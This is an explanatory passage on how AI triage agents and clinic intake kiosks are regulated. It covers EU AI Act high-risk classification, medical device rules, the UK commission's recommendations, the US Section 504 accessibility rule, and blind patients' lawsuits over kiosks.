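It is also uncertain which intake systems count as high-risk. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, software that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that judges urgency for a mental health crisis service, but software that only schedules appointments is not. An agent that sorts requests to a family doctor into urgent and routine falls between these examples. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) says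 that if one module of a larger system is high-risk, the whole system may be, so adding emergency triage to a booking agent could make the whole agent high-risk. The law firm adds that having a clinician review the output doesn't take a listed use out of the high-risk category. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft when the firm wrote, and they are not binding.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not cover this duty.

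Software that helps diagnose patients or decide their treatment can also be a medical device, which brings separate duties to show that it is safe. A triage tool that is a device and also on the AI Act's list must meet both sets of rules. Both Finnish symptom checkers are medical devices, and Savolainen and Kujala mention that safety requirements, such as repeating questions, may make them harder to use. A manufacturer therefore has to test the safeguards on patients too, because a repeated question does not protect a tired patient who quits because of it.

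The UK regulates AI in healthcare under its own medical device rules, which probably don't cover an agent that only takes messages but may cover one that rates urgency. In the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, the commission's chairs write that AI should reduce inequality. The commission's recommendations have no legal force yet. The government and the MHRA still have to consider them, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*.

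### American rules on websites and kiosks

American law is more specific about websites. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money and so covers most hospitals and many clinics. The rule requires their websites and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, including forms run by outside suppliers. The original deadlines were 11 May 2026 for organisations with 15 or more employees and 10 May 2027 for smaller ones. Agencies sometimes postpone such dates, so a clinic needs to check which one is in force. Version 2.1 predates the criteria on logins and repeated questions, and a clinic could comply fully while still using medical terms such as "dyspnoea" for shortness of breath.

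The same rule sets no technical standard for kiosks, but it forbids excluding disabled people from services. In its explanation, the department accepts that a clinic with an inaccessible kiosk can let disabled patients go straight to staff at the desk. Clinics therefore have to test the staffed desk too, since a patient who cannot use the kiosk must be able to find the desk and get served without a longer wait.

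Blind patients have sued over check-in kiosks under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The best-known case is against Labcorp, a chain of medical laboratories, over touchscreen kiosks that they could not use without help. Labcorp argued that patients could check in with staff instead. Lower courts allowed the case to proceed as a class action on behalf of blind patients, and a California law setting minimum damages of $4,000 per violation made the potential cost very large. The Supreme Court agreed to consider whether such a class could include people who had suffered no injury, but dismissed the case on 5 June 2025 without deciding, which left the class action in place. Patients also sued Quest Diagnostics, a rival chain, over its kiosks.

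These claims are based on disability, so a sighted patient who cannot read the kiosk's questions because he left school at 14 would probably have no similar claim. A clinic could meet every accessibility rule described here without ever testing the kiosk with patients like him.
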